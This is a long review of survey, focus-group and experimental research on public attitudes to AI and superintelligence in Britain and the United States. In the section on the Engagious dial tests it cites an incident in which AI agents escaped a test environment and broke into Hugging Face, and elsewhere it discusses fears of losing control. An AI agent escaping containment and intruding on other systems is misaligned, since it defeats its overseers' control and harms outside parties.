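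*The UK leads the world in AI scepticism*, from the British technology news site UKTN, reports considerable opposition to superintelligence in Britain and describes the British public as among the most sceptical in the world about the future of AI. This fits Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that Britain was among the countries with the strongest preference for safety. In Ipsos's survey, 39 percent of the British trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 54 percent globally. Peers who asked ministers for tighter control of superintelligence in early 2026 were probably closer to public opinion than the ministers were, although the public had not heard the arguments about enforcement that divided the House of Lords.

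### Findings that hold across wordings and sponsors

Very few Americans want AI to develop faster. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports an early result from a survey by the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to non-human minds. Later results appear in the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), which covers AP-NORC's September poll.

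| Survey | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026, in the Los Angeles Times | 64% | 27% | 8% | none reported |

Pew and AP-NORC found almost the same share of people saying "too fast", although only Pew reported a "not sure" group. AP-NORC had larger shares for both "about right" and "too slow". This suggests that people who aren't offered an easy way to say they are unsure mostly choose one of those two answers, and that people who say "too fast" hold that view firmly. The polls were seven months apart, so changes in opinion could have hidden a larger effect from the answer options. An Economist/YouGov poll reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) put the "too fast" share at 71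 percent in May.

Public preferences about the pace of AI development are less certain. In 2023, the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between going "slowly and deliberately" and speeding up, and 82 percent chose to go slowly. In the same year, Public First also offered the option of continuing at around the same pace, which 39 percent chose, while 33 percent wanted to slow development and 11 percent wanted to accelerate it. Support for slowing down apparently depends heavily on whether a survey offers a middle option, while support for acceleration was about a tenth in both surveys.

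Competition with China moves that last figure more than anything else. The December 2025 poll in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful development and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development and two in ten chose rapid advancement. Even America's New Majority Project, whose respondents had first considered the Chinese threat, found only a third in favor of speed.

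When pollsters ask separately about competing with China and about safety, people tend to want both. Most of CBS's respondents thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, and they also wanted development to slow down. Support for competing was weaker in Pew Research Center's (2026) survey, where 43 percent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI and 22 percent thought it not too important or not important at all. When people have to choose, they usually choose caution. In the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll, 67 percent wanted to restrict how powerful models could become even if American companies might fall behind China, and 14 percent disagreed. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) also found a majority for stricter rules, even at the risk of falling behind.

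More Americans are concerned about AI than excited by it, and polls from different sponsors agree on this. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) offered "equally concerned and excited" as the middle answer, and 37 percent chose it, leaving 52 percent more concerned and 9 percent more excited. The AI Policy Institute's poll that month instead offered "totally neutral", which only 19 percent chose, leaving 56 percent concerned and 18 percent excited. The concerned share differed by only four points between the two polls, but the excited share was twice as large in the second. Many people who are excited about AI evidently also have worries, and report them when the answer options allow it. Quinnipiac University, which has no campaign to support, also found more concern than excitement in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

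Surveys also consistently find support for government oversight, but the level of support varies. The AI Policy Institute asked about oversight in eight ways in June 2026 and found between 59 and 78 percent in favour. The lowest figure came from a question that gave arguments for and against government testing, and the highest from a choice between compulsory safety measures and no regulation. In 2023 Monmouth University and Rethink Priorities asked almost the same question, whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Monmouth found 55 percent in favour and Rethink Priorities 70 percent. Support was less clear in a survey across all 50 states included in Stanford HAI's report, where 41 percent of Americans feared that federal regulation would not go far enough, 27 percent feared that it would go too far, and about a third were not sure.

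Surveys by CBS and the Future of Life Institute found that few people trust AI companies to manage the technology by themselves, and Gallup (2026) reports that 27 percent of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. Yet when Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, the technology industry came first with 28 percent, followed by state governments with 26 percent, Congress with 24 percent and the president with 11 percent. About one in ten wanted no regulation. The industry came first because the 61 percent who chose government were split among three options.

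## How people explain their views of advanced AI in their own words

When Fox News asked American voters who should oversee AI, 28 percent chose the technology industry. Some may have trusted the companies, while others may have distrusted politicians more or thought that only engineers understand the technology. The percentage doesn't show why people chose the industry, so researchers also use interviews, focus groups and open-ended questions, in which people answer in their own words.

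These methods show what people associate with AI, but small studies can't show how common a view is. If nobody in a random sample of 48 people mentioned a fear, up to about 6 percent of the population could still hold it. Focus groups are even worse for estimating how common a view is, because organisers choose participants for particular traits and participants may follow whoever speaks first. Explaining a view can also change it, because people asked for their reasons may find they have few.

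Researchers can count the answers to an open question in a large survey, but they are then counting whatever came to mind first. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) covers 5,023 American adults surveyed in June 2025. According to the chapter *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI*, 57 percent rated the risks to society as high, and the researchers asked for the main reason. New Space Economy (2025), a website that summarised the results, gives the most common answers from this group:

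- AI erodes human abilities and connections (27 percent)
- it spreads inaccurate information (18 percent)
- people lose control of it (17 percent)
- people use it for scams, hacking and other malicious purposes (11 percent)
- it destroys jobs (9 percent)

About a tenth of all adults gave loss of control as their main reason for seeing high risks. When the AI Policy Institute read likely voters a statement about a serious risk of losing control, 84 percent agreed. The true level of worry probably lies between these figures, as with the polls on extinction.

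Software may make it easier to interview many people in depth. *Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) describes a platform on which a language model can interview thousands of people. YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask Americans what they would tell the leaders of the largest AI companies, and found 13 themes in the answers, including a wish to keep AI firmly under human control. But the participants had volunteered to chat with an AI. In King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), 48 percent of the British public said they would rather avoid AI technologies altogether, and few of those people are likely to volunteer for such an interview.

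### Six mindsets in Britain

The most detailed British study, *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026), combines a survey with focus groups. The research organisation Diffusion surveyed 2,911 adults in November and December 2025 and used latent class analysis to sort them into six "mindsets". This method assumes that a population contains a few hidden groups whose members tend to answer in similar ways. It estimates each group's size and typical answers, then matches respondents to the groups they resemble most.

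The researchers still have to choose the number of groups. A statistical score helps by rewarding a closer fit to the data and penalising each extra group. Stone combined this score with his judgement about which groups made sense. He kept the structure of an earlier Californian study but split one of its groups in two. The total of six therefore depends partly on his judgement, and British opinion could be divided into a different number of groups.

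| Mindset | Share of adults | Concerned about AI | Excited about AI | Have used AI | Expect the wealthiest to benefit most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 16.3% | 27% | 58% | 81% | 52% |
| Hopeful Regulators | 12.8% | 46% | 42% | 83% | 61% |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16.3% | 81% | 6% | 82% | 86% |
| Uncertain Middle | 11.1% | 62% | 14% | 44% | 49% |
| Alarmed Populists | 19.5% | 97% | under 1% | 52% | 88% |
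| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24.1% | 83% | 5% | 31% | 63% |

The groups were defined partly by people's concern, excitement and beliefs about who gains, so some of the differences in the table, such as the high concern among Alarmed Populists, are to be expected. The column on AI use is more informative. In the three groups that use AI most, the share who are concerned ranges from 27 to 81 percent, so using AI evidently doesn't determine what people think of it.

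Stone goes further and argues that many people worry because they understand AI. His evidence is an "AI Literacy Index", which he describes as a measure of demonstrated understanding. But according to his methodology section, the index averages nine self-ratings of familiarity with AI's risks, concepts and technologies. People may misjudge their own familiarity, so the index cannot show that the worried are well informed. A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe, but experts who were already worried may have been more likely to study the subject.

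### Power and exclusion in the focus groups

In April 2026 Diffusion held five online focus groups with 48 participants in all. Many talked about AI as something that powerful people were doing to everyone else. Diane, a former teacher in Lancashire (all names are pseudonyms), said, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." Kirstie, a parent in the East Midlands, expected companies to make ordinary people dependent on AI and then stop paying salaries. Nita, a civil servant, said that current and former staff of the leading AI companies dominated the bodies that advise government on AI.

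Other participants described machines shutting people out. Stephen, a retiree, said his 83-year-old father, who can't read or write, gets machines when he rings the doctor. Dionne, a jobseeker, received a rejection before she had finished submitting her application, and concluded that software had turned her down. She was guessing, but an applicant has no easy way to check. Flora, an employment lawyer, said ordinary people have no reliable way to challenge such a decision in court.

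Stone reports that participants in every group said, unprompted, that the rich will capture the gains. That claim seems too strong. Mira was answering a question about who would benefit when she said "Not us. Just the billionaires". Every group also discussed the state of the country and a campaign message about copyright. No group consisted of Market Optimists or Disengaged Traditionalists, who together are 40 percent of adults.

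Surveys provide better evidence that the belief is widespread. In Diffusion's survey, 68 percent of respondents expected the wealthiest households and corporations to benefit most, though the only other choices were working and middle-class people or "not sure". In April 2026, King's College London reported that 65 percent of the public expected the benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, while only 7 percent thought society would share them fairly.

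### What Americans said aloud

*Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), by the American polling firm Slingshot Strategies, draws on recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults, collected between 23 March and 3 April 2026. Analysts transcribed the answers and sorted them into categories. The firm calls this method a "focus poll". When it asked how people felt about AI, the largest category was "concerned but mixed", with 33 percent. The most common worries were lack of regulation, job losses, and misinformation and deepfakes.

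The size of a category such as "mixed" depends on how the analysts define it. Slingshot Strategies quotes a man in Ohio who found AI "scary and intriguing at the same time", thought it could be dangerous in the wrong hands and was enjoying it for now. One coder might call that mixed and another mildly positive. In its summary, the firm doesn't define the categories or report how often coders agreed. The Pew Research Center says that for one of its own surveys it compared a language model's coding with that of human coders and revised the instructions until the two agreed 89 percent of the time.

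Most of the later questions gave people something to react to. Before asking about jobs, Slingshot quoted an AI executive's warning that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. Forty-eight percent then expressed fear or firm opposition. That shows how people respond to an alarming forecast, but not how many were already afraid. The points that respondents added themselves are more revealing:

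- A few noted that even the people building AI did not seem to feel in control of it.
- Several saw a contradiction in Elon Musk's warning about AI while building it.
- Several brought up the bombing of a girls' school when asked about AI and military targeting in Iran.
- One woman opposed AI in war because in Hollywood films "it never ends well".

Answers also changed with the example in the question. Most respondents leaned against AI in war when the question described a company's refusal to allow mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but a plurality supported the military's use of AI to process data and identify targets in Iran. Slingshot attributes this to the difference between abstract and specific questions, though the two questions also described different uses of AI. If Slingshot is right, that is a reason to be cautious about opinions on superintelligence, because nobody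 can yet ask about a specific case of it.

### The experiences people draw on

Few people have a theory of machine intelligence, so they reason about AI from more familiar subjects, most often work. They expect AI to harm other people's jobs more than their own. In the King's College London study, 57 percent of the public expected widespread unemployment, while 55 percent of workers were not worried about AI replacing their own job. Some of Slingshot's respondents said AI had already affected them, including a musician in California who objected that companies use artists' past work without paying current artists.

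Parents and teachers often talk about children first when they explain their views of AI. Diane described chatbots that go along with a user who expresses suicidal thoughts, and Stone found that 34 percent of British adults were "extremely" concerned about AI threatening children's safety. People also have good experiences with chatbots. British adults who had used AI were nearly three times as likely to be excited about it as those who had not, although people who are already excited about AI are also more likely to try it.

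People distrust AI companies without knowing much about them. Most of Slingshot's respondents could not tell the companies apart well enough to say much. In a Blue Rose Research poll of 4,655 people, published by the campaign group Climate Power (2026), 79 percent had not heard enough about Anthropic to judge it, and 35 percent could not judge OpenAI. Seventy-eight percent viewed Google favourably, even though it develops some of the most advanced AI. Americans who say they distrust "AI companies" may be thinking of a vague group of newer companies rather than the firms they use every day.

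### The part played by fiction

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study stories about AI, examined 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They found four hopes, each with a matching fear:

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Much longer lives | Losing one's human identity |
| Freedom from work | Becoming redundant |
| Machines that fulfil every desire | People no longer needing one another |
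| Power over others | Machines turning against people |

In their account, control connects the two columns, because a robot army that gives its owner power threatens that owner when it stops obeying.

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal presented eight stories about AI to a representative British sample. A quarter of respondents thought that AI meant robots. Stories about automation were the best known, followed by the idea of AI becoming more powerful than humans. Only two of the eight, in which AI makes life easier or longer, produced more excitement than concern.

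People who know these stories did not necessarily get their fears from them. Someone who already distrusts machines may mention *The Terminator* because others will understand the reference.

Stone asked respondents to explain AI to a friend who knew little about it, without mentioning fiction in the question, and coded the metaphors in 2,758 answers. *From tools to thieves* (2025) sets out the reasoning behind this method, which is that a metaphor can reveal a view that people find hard to state directly. Brains and minds accounted for 23.8 percent of the answers and machines for 21.9 percent. Another 10.8 percent, rising to 18 percent among Alarmed Populists, described AI as supernatural, as science fiction or as beyond human control. One of these respondents wrote, "You're playing with fire. Terminator." This category includes more than films, so explicit references to films must be rarer.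 A minority seem to take their vocabulary from fiction, while most people describe something closer to a computer or a brain.

### Poor today, dangerous tomorrow

A single question about concern does not separate the several judgements that make up a person's view of AI. *VET* (Morris, 2026) distinguishes three of them in a framework for analysing American media coverage. Valence is how good or bad someone thinks AI is, effectiveness is how well they think it works, and trajectory is how fast they think it will change, including technical progress, adoption and the effect on society.

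In Morris's framework, "AI Doom" combines negative valence with high effectiveness and a fast trajectory, and "AI Hype" differs only in having positive valence. Morris merges effectiveness and trajectory into one axis when she draws the framework as a grid, because they usually go together in media stories. Ordinary people may combine effectiveness and trajectory differently.

Carol, an invented example, is a 58-year-old bookkeeper in Ohio. Her chatbot adds up columns wrongly and cites tax rules that don't exist, so she thinks it works poorly. Her opinion is common. YouGov (2026) found that 47 percent of Americans aged 45 and over thought AI was worse than humans at thinking and reasoning. But Carol remembers that two years ago the chatbot couldn't read a spreadsheet at all. She expects it to overtake her within ten years, and she doubts that anyone will be able to control what comes after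 it.

Carol might tell one pollster that AI is overrated and another that nobody should build superintelligence. Her answers are consistent because the first is about AI's effectiveness and the second is about its trajectory. The three separate dimensions describe her views well, but she doesn't fit naturally on the two-way grid. News of another chatbot mistake would not reassure her, and it might make her also fear that employers will put an unreliable system in charge of something important before it improves.

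### Where arguments about AI risk diverge

In *Why They Disagree*, first posted in 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the points where people's arguments about AI diverge. Two people might agree about a chatbot's mistakes, for example, but disagree about whether to fear superintelligence. The researchers used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI between 2018 and 2026. They broke each argument into premises, which could be current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or value judgements.

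The researchers then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for incompatible premises. They called a disagreement a "root" if it would remain after the speakers had settled the others. If people disagreed equally often about every kind of premise, each kind's share of root disagreements would match its share of premises. The table compares the two shares in the debates about extinction and jobs, leaving out definitions.

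| Kind of premise | Extinction: share of premises | Extinction: share of root disagreements | Jobs: share of premises | Jobs: share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, while Yampolskiy thinks a single failure could be irreversible. Carol and her neighbour similarly disagree about what the machines will become.

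The guests were mostly experts or close to the field, so their arguments may not resemble the public's. Speakers also left 42.5 percent of their value judgements unstated, so the language models had to infer them. Two human reviewers had no objection to 196 of the 200 arguments they checked, which suggests that the models extracted the arguments well but doesn't prove that they found every unstated value judgement. Koçak and colleagues found values and definitions more prominent in arguments about AI companions, where people disagree about what counts as a real relationship, but that sample was too small to rule out chance.

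### Fear of machines and distrust of their owners

In the focus groups, distrust of the people who own the machines did not always come with fear of superintelligence. Kirstie thought the powerful would use AI to take people's wages, but she dismissed talk of AI escaping control as "scaremongering" and compared it to the panic before the year 2000. Freya, in the same group, said that people could just "pull the plug out". Whatever they thought of technology companies, neither feared a superintelligence, because they did not believe a machine could escape.

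The survey results are consistent with this, though the questions were about AI in general. Among Market Optimists, 52 percent expected the wealthiest to benefit most, but only 27 percent were concerned. The Uncertain Middle were slightly less likely to expect this, at 49 percent, but 62 percent were concerned. Expecting the wealthiest to benefit most is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for concern. The two beliefs do often occur together, most clearly among Alarmed Populists, who are the most likely both to expect the wealthy to gain and to describe AI in mythical terms.

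Only 7.5 percent of the metaphors Stone coded concerned power and hierarchy, and some of those just compared AI to a junior assistant, so his coding doesn't support his claim that the public sees AI as "a question of power first". Koçak and colleagues found that the podcast guests who were pessimistic about extinction mostly argued that people would lose control of the machines, whereas arguments about who gains were prominent among those pessimistic about jobs.

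People's views about who owns AI affect whether they think anyone can do anything about its dangers. In *Scary Robots*, respondents felt they had no control over AI's development, and some attributed this to the power of corporations or governments. Stone traced 282 chains of reasoning in his focus groups and found that talk of machines outpacing people tended to end in dread and resignation, while talk of the rich and powerful more often led to demands for action. This finding rests on only 48 participants, of whom he classed 13 as ready to demand action, 9 as resigned and 26 as both.

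Fearing superintelligence usually requires believing that people could lose control of it and that somebody will build it anyway. Distrust of companies makes the second belief more plausible but has little bearing on the first. Researchers could test this by describing the same superintelligence to two random groups, telling one that a technology company owned it and the other that a body they trusted did. In Britain that body could not be the government, because 80 percent of Stone's respondents did not trust it to control AI. If fear depended mainly on who owned the superintelligence, it would fall sharply in the second group, though Freya would presumably give the same answer in either group as long as she could unplug the system.

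## What arguments and messages do to people's views

A survey experiment can test whether people fear a superintelligence more when a company owns it. A computer randomly assigns participants to read different descriptions, which spreads worried and indifferent people about evenly across the groups. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the descriptions caused the difference. Comparing people who chose to read about AI risk with people who didn't would prove little, because the readers were probably more worried than average beforehand.

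### How a survey experiment measures an effect

One group usually serves as a control group and reads nothing, or something unrelated. The estimated effect of a message is the difference in means:

$$\text{effect} = \bar{Y}_{\text{message}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

where each *Ȳ* is a group's average answer. Suppose, to invent an example, that 500 people read an article about superintelligence and another 500 don't. On a five-point scale of concern, the readers average 3.4 and the control group 3.1, so the effect is 0.3 points. If answers have a standard deviation of 1.2, the margin of error on the difference is about ±0.15, and chance is an unlikely explanation. Researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation (here giving 0.25) so that they can compare studies with different scales.

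An average effect of 0.3 could mean that 30 readers in every 100 moved up one point, or that fewer readers moved further. The experiment can't show which readers moved, because nobody knows how a particular reader would have answered without the article.

The messages in these experiments use framing, information or persuasion. Framing emphasizes one consideration, for example by describing AI development as a race with China or as a threat to jobs. Information tells people something they may not have known, such as that leading companies are trying to build a superintelligence. Persuasion gives them reasons to accept a conclusion. The distinction affects how to interpret a result, because people who respond to a new fact have learned something, but a frame about jobs may only have led them to think about jobs when they answered.

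Real messages often mix the three. Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes psychological research, gave 200 randomly chosen participants one-sentence definitions of 16 concerns about AI. It gave 203 others the same definitions plus longer descriptions with examples. This is an information experiment, but vivid examples can also alarm people. With groups of this size, a difference would have to be about a fifth of a standard deviation to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so the experiment could miss smaller effects.

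### Whether warnings of extinction distract people from present harms

A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Part of the worry behind such appeals is that people have a limited capacity for concern, so fear of extinction leaves them less concerned about biased software or lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, all from the United States except for 1,500 British participants in the second experiment.

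Participants saw five headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed average ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests, and a dash means the article gives no estimate.

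| What people rated | Study 1 (1–5 scale) | Study 2 (1–10 scale) | Study 3 (1–5 scale) | Study 3 (1–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28* | – | +0.25* | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18* | – | +0.12 | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | – | +0.36 | – | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | – | –0.42 | – | +0.11 |

The adjustment is needed because the researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests at the usual 5 percent level, three or four would look significant by chance even if headlines had no effect.

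The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which only just missed significance after the adjustment. Study 3 found a small rise instead. It was larger, with 4,800 participants, and had each of them rate every statement rather than one chosen at random. The published figures for that rise imply a margin of error of nearly 0.3 points, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale would be hard to reconcile with Study 3. In Study 1, the existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of immediate harm, but the control group read nothing about AI, so any alarming news about it could have had that effect.

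Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, but rated the two about equally serious if they occurred. Many people who seem unworried about extinction may therefore consider it serious but unlikely.

However, a rating scale does not make participants choose between the two kinds of harm. They can give both an eight, but a legislature has limited time to address them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes's wording in a University of Zurich statement was more careful than her article's title. She said that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

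People with established views may be harder to persuade with a short text. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, AI experts rated their agreement with statements before and after reading a short text on AI risk, and none of the texts changed their beliefs significantly.

### Jobs, children and the race with China

A message can raise concern without making people want to act. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues looked for messages that would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. The researchers, who include Seismic Foundation staff, openly argue for mobilising the public.

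The study used maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. A message scores well if people pick it as most compelling more often than as least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed closely by messages about children, whose scores varied least from message to message. Existential risk ranked last of the six themes overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

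Each question asks respondents to pick a "best" and a "worst" message, so some message has to come last even if all 18 would persuade people. The test had no control group, so it cannot show whether the existential messages made respondents less willing to act, had no effect or worked slightly less well than the others. Respondents were also judging what would move them, which people often get wrong. Trippenbach and colleagues report that focus-group participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. It is therefore less certain than the scores suggest that messages about jobs work best.

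The researchers attribute the weak result for extinction partly to people avoiding reminders of death, and partly to their having no personal experience to compare it with. The message test doesn't distinguish these explanations from the simpler one that people find extinction unlikely. The researchers also discuss an apparent counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which they credit with changing opinion on nuclear war. They argue that nuclear destruction was not abstract to viewers, who knew about Hiroshima and many of whom remembered the Second World War.

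This ranking is compatible with the Zurich experiments, because headlines about extinction can make people think AI is more dangerous and still motivate them less than a message about their children does.

Evidence on the race frame is more limited. An older experiment, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, tested several messages about an AI arms race between the two countries, and most did little to change what Americans wanted. One message produced a 27 percent drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. Respondents who read it were also more likely to treat the survey's two policy statements as incompatible, while other groups agreed with both to a similar degree.

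Unlike these experiments, the polls that mention China had no control group. America's New Majority Project asked people the same question before and after reminding them of the Chinese threat, but no group answered twice without the reminder. Change Research found a majority for stricter rules in both March 2025 and 2026, but it asked all its respondents about the trade-off with competitiveness, so neither poll can show how many would have answered differently if nobody had mentioned competition.

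### The Harvard talk by Nate Soares

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that he began with a hypothetical in which scientists claim to be breeding highly intelligent "razor crabs" to control robots, factories and weapons. He said a listener might laugh at first but should worry once the scientists showed some progress.

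The talk lasted about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then questioned Soares for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave immediately before and after the event. For the main question, respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

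The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band. This looks like a jump of 20 points, but the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Twenty-nine moved up and six moved down. The change depended strongly on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
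|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | –4 points |

The "expert" row is based on two people who lowered their estimates, so it is very weak evidence. Average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the largest increase among people with little prior familiarity. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority had little room to rise and went from 93 to 96 percent, but the share who strongly agreed grew from 73 to 85 percent.

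This audience was already far from typical before Soares spoke. Its median estimate was 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, though the researchers were not told to assume unimpeded development. Seventy percent of American voters in a 2023 poll, and about 40 percent of the Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey, agreed with the statement about a global priority. A talk that moves people who chose to spend an evening hearing about extinction might bore or annoy people who would never have come.

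Twenty-nine people raised their estimates and six lowered them. That split would be very unlikely if people were equally likely to move either way, so something at the event probably raised the estimates. The study had no control group, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from the arguments. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt social pressure to give higher estimates after the talk. They treat the accompanying rise in confidence as a sign of real belief change, but spending an hour among sympathetic people could also have made participants more confident.

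Two features of the survey add to the doubt. Forty people answered only the first questionnaire, and they may have been the least convinced. The organisers also asked about prior familiarity only after the event. People whom Soares had just surprised might have rated their earlier knowledge as "a little", which would exaggerate the difference between newcomers and everyone else.

The organisers could easily have run a fairer test by asking a random half of the audience for their estimates before the talk and the other half afterwards. This would at least have removed the effect of answering twice. To isolate the effect of the arguments, they would have needed to randomly assign people to this talk or a different event, such as a talk by a critic of Soares.

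### The Engagious dial tests

Dial tests are meant to show campaigners which sentence in a speech works. Participants turn a dial or move a slider as they listen, up when they like what they hear and down when they don't. Software averages the readings moment by moment and plots them against the script. A moderator then usually asks the group about the peaks and dips.

The research firm Engagious ran two rounds of these tests in July and August 2026 with separate categories of participants: conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), one sequence of messages in favour of safety rules worked with all of them:

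1. Problems people already see, including lost jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. A recent case of AI getting out of control, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face.
3. Future dangers, from people using AI to cause a catastrophe to AI threatening humanity by itself.
4. Specific government measures, such as federal testing, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch".

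The second step was new in August. In July, the script supported the future dangers with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing and conservatives did not, which may have been due more to the speakers than to the argument. The August script replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had not heard. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says dangers that had sounded like fearmongering now seemed plausible.

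Conservatives remained wary of "more regulation" in general but reluctantly accepted specific measures. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement. Liberals liked the measures, though some doubted that companies would obey them or that government could enforce them. Participants had already supported the policies in July whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so making future dangers believable may matter less for winning support than the sequence implies.

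Besides adding the break-in, the August script replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is dehumanising, and it admitted that the dangers sounded like Hollywood. Any of these changes, or differences between the participants in each round, could have improved the reaction. The firm also did not compare different orders of the same messages, so it has not shown that present problems need to come first. It tested an optimistic script too and found the arguments weak, but a more skilful advocate might have written a better one.

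Engagious does not name a sponsor or report the number of participants or their scores. Its focus on finding a "compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails" suggests that the work was meant to help advocates of regulation. Dial readings also record people's reactions to a sentence as they hear it, with no opponent to answer it. A participant who turns her dial up at the story of the escaped agents may return to her earlier view within days if someone tells her that companies have fixed the problem.

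### Experiments on technology that does not exist yet

The August groups reacted to a real incident, but nobody can show participants a superintelligence. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) proposes a way to study reactions to future technology before it arrives. Researchers place people in controlled simulations of a possible future, vary one feature at a time and measure what they think and do. The simulation might be a written description, a mock phone app or virtual reality. In one study, participants worked for a robot boss whose decisions came from hidden experimenters.

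The main example is driverless cars. Starting in 2016, researchers asked people how such a car should behave if it could not avoid killing somebody. As citizens, people wanted cars to save as many lives as possible, but as buyers they preferred a car that protected its passengers. A similar conflict could easily arise with advanced AI. Someone might support a moratorium and still pay for the most capable assistant on the market, and an ordinary poll about the moratorium would not show this.

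The method faces three threats to its validity. Participants may be poor at predicting how they would feel in an unfamiliar world, and they have to fill the gaps in a brief description, perhaps from films. The real technology may also turn out differently from the one described. About twenty years ago, researchers asked people about using nanotechnology to enhance their minds, but nanotechnology did not develop in that direction. Finally, society changes in the meantime. For example, the COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots.

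More realistic simulations help only with the first problem, and they may lead participants towards the experimenters' own vision of the future. Rahwan and colleagues therefore recommend studying technologies that already exist at least as small prototypes, have effects that appear quickly and would change society only moderately. Superintelligence fits all three criteria poorly. They advise researchers to break AI into narrower applications, such as machines that decide which patients doctors should treat first. An experiment on an office agent that exceeds its instructions would be feasible by this standard, but researchers might learn little from it about a machine that no one could switch off.

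*The As-If Machine* (2026), a University of Michigan study, tested a way to make distant risks feel personal. Participants wrote a story about their own lives under a policy scenario while an AI system suggested concrete details. Writing the story made the risk feel closer than reading a standard description did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellite cybersecurity, the two areas studied. The effects were 0.80 and 0.90 when compared with writing about something unrelated.

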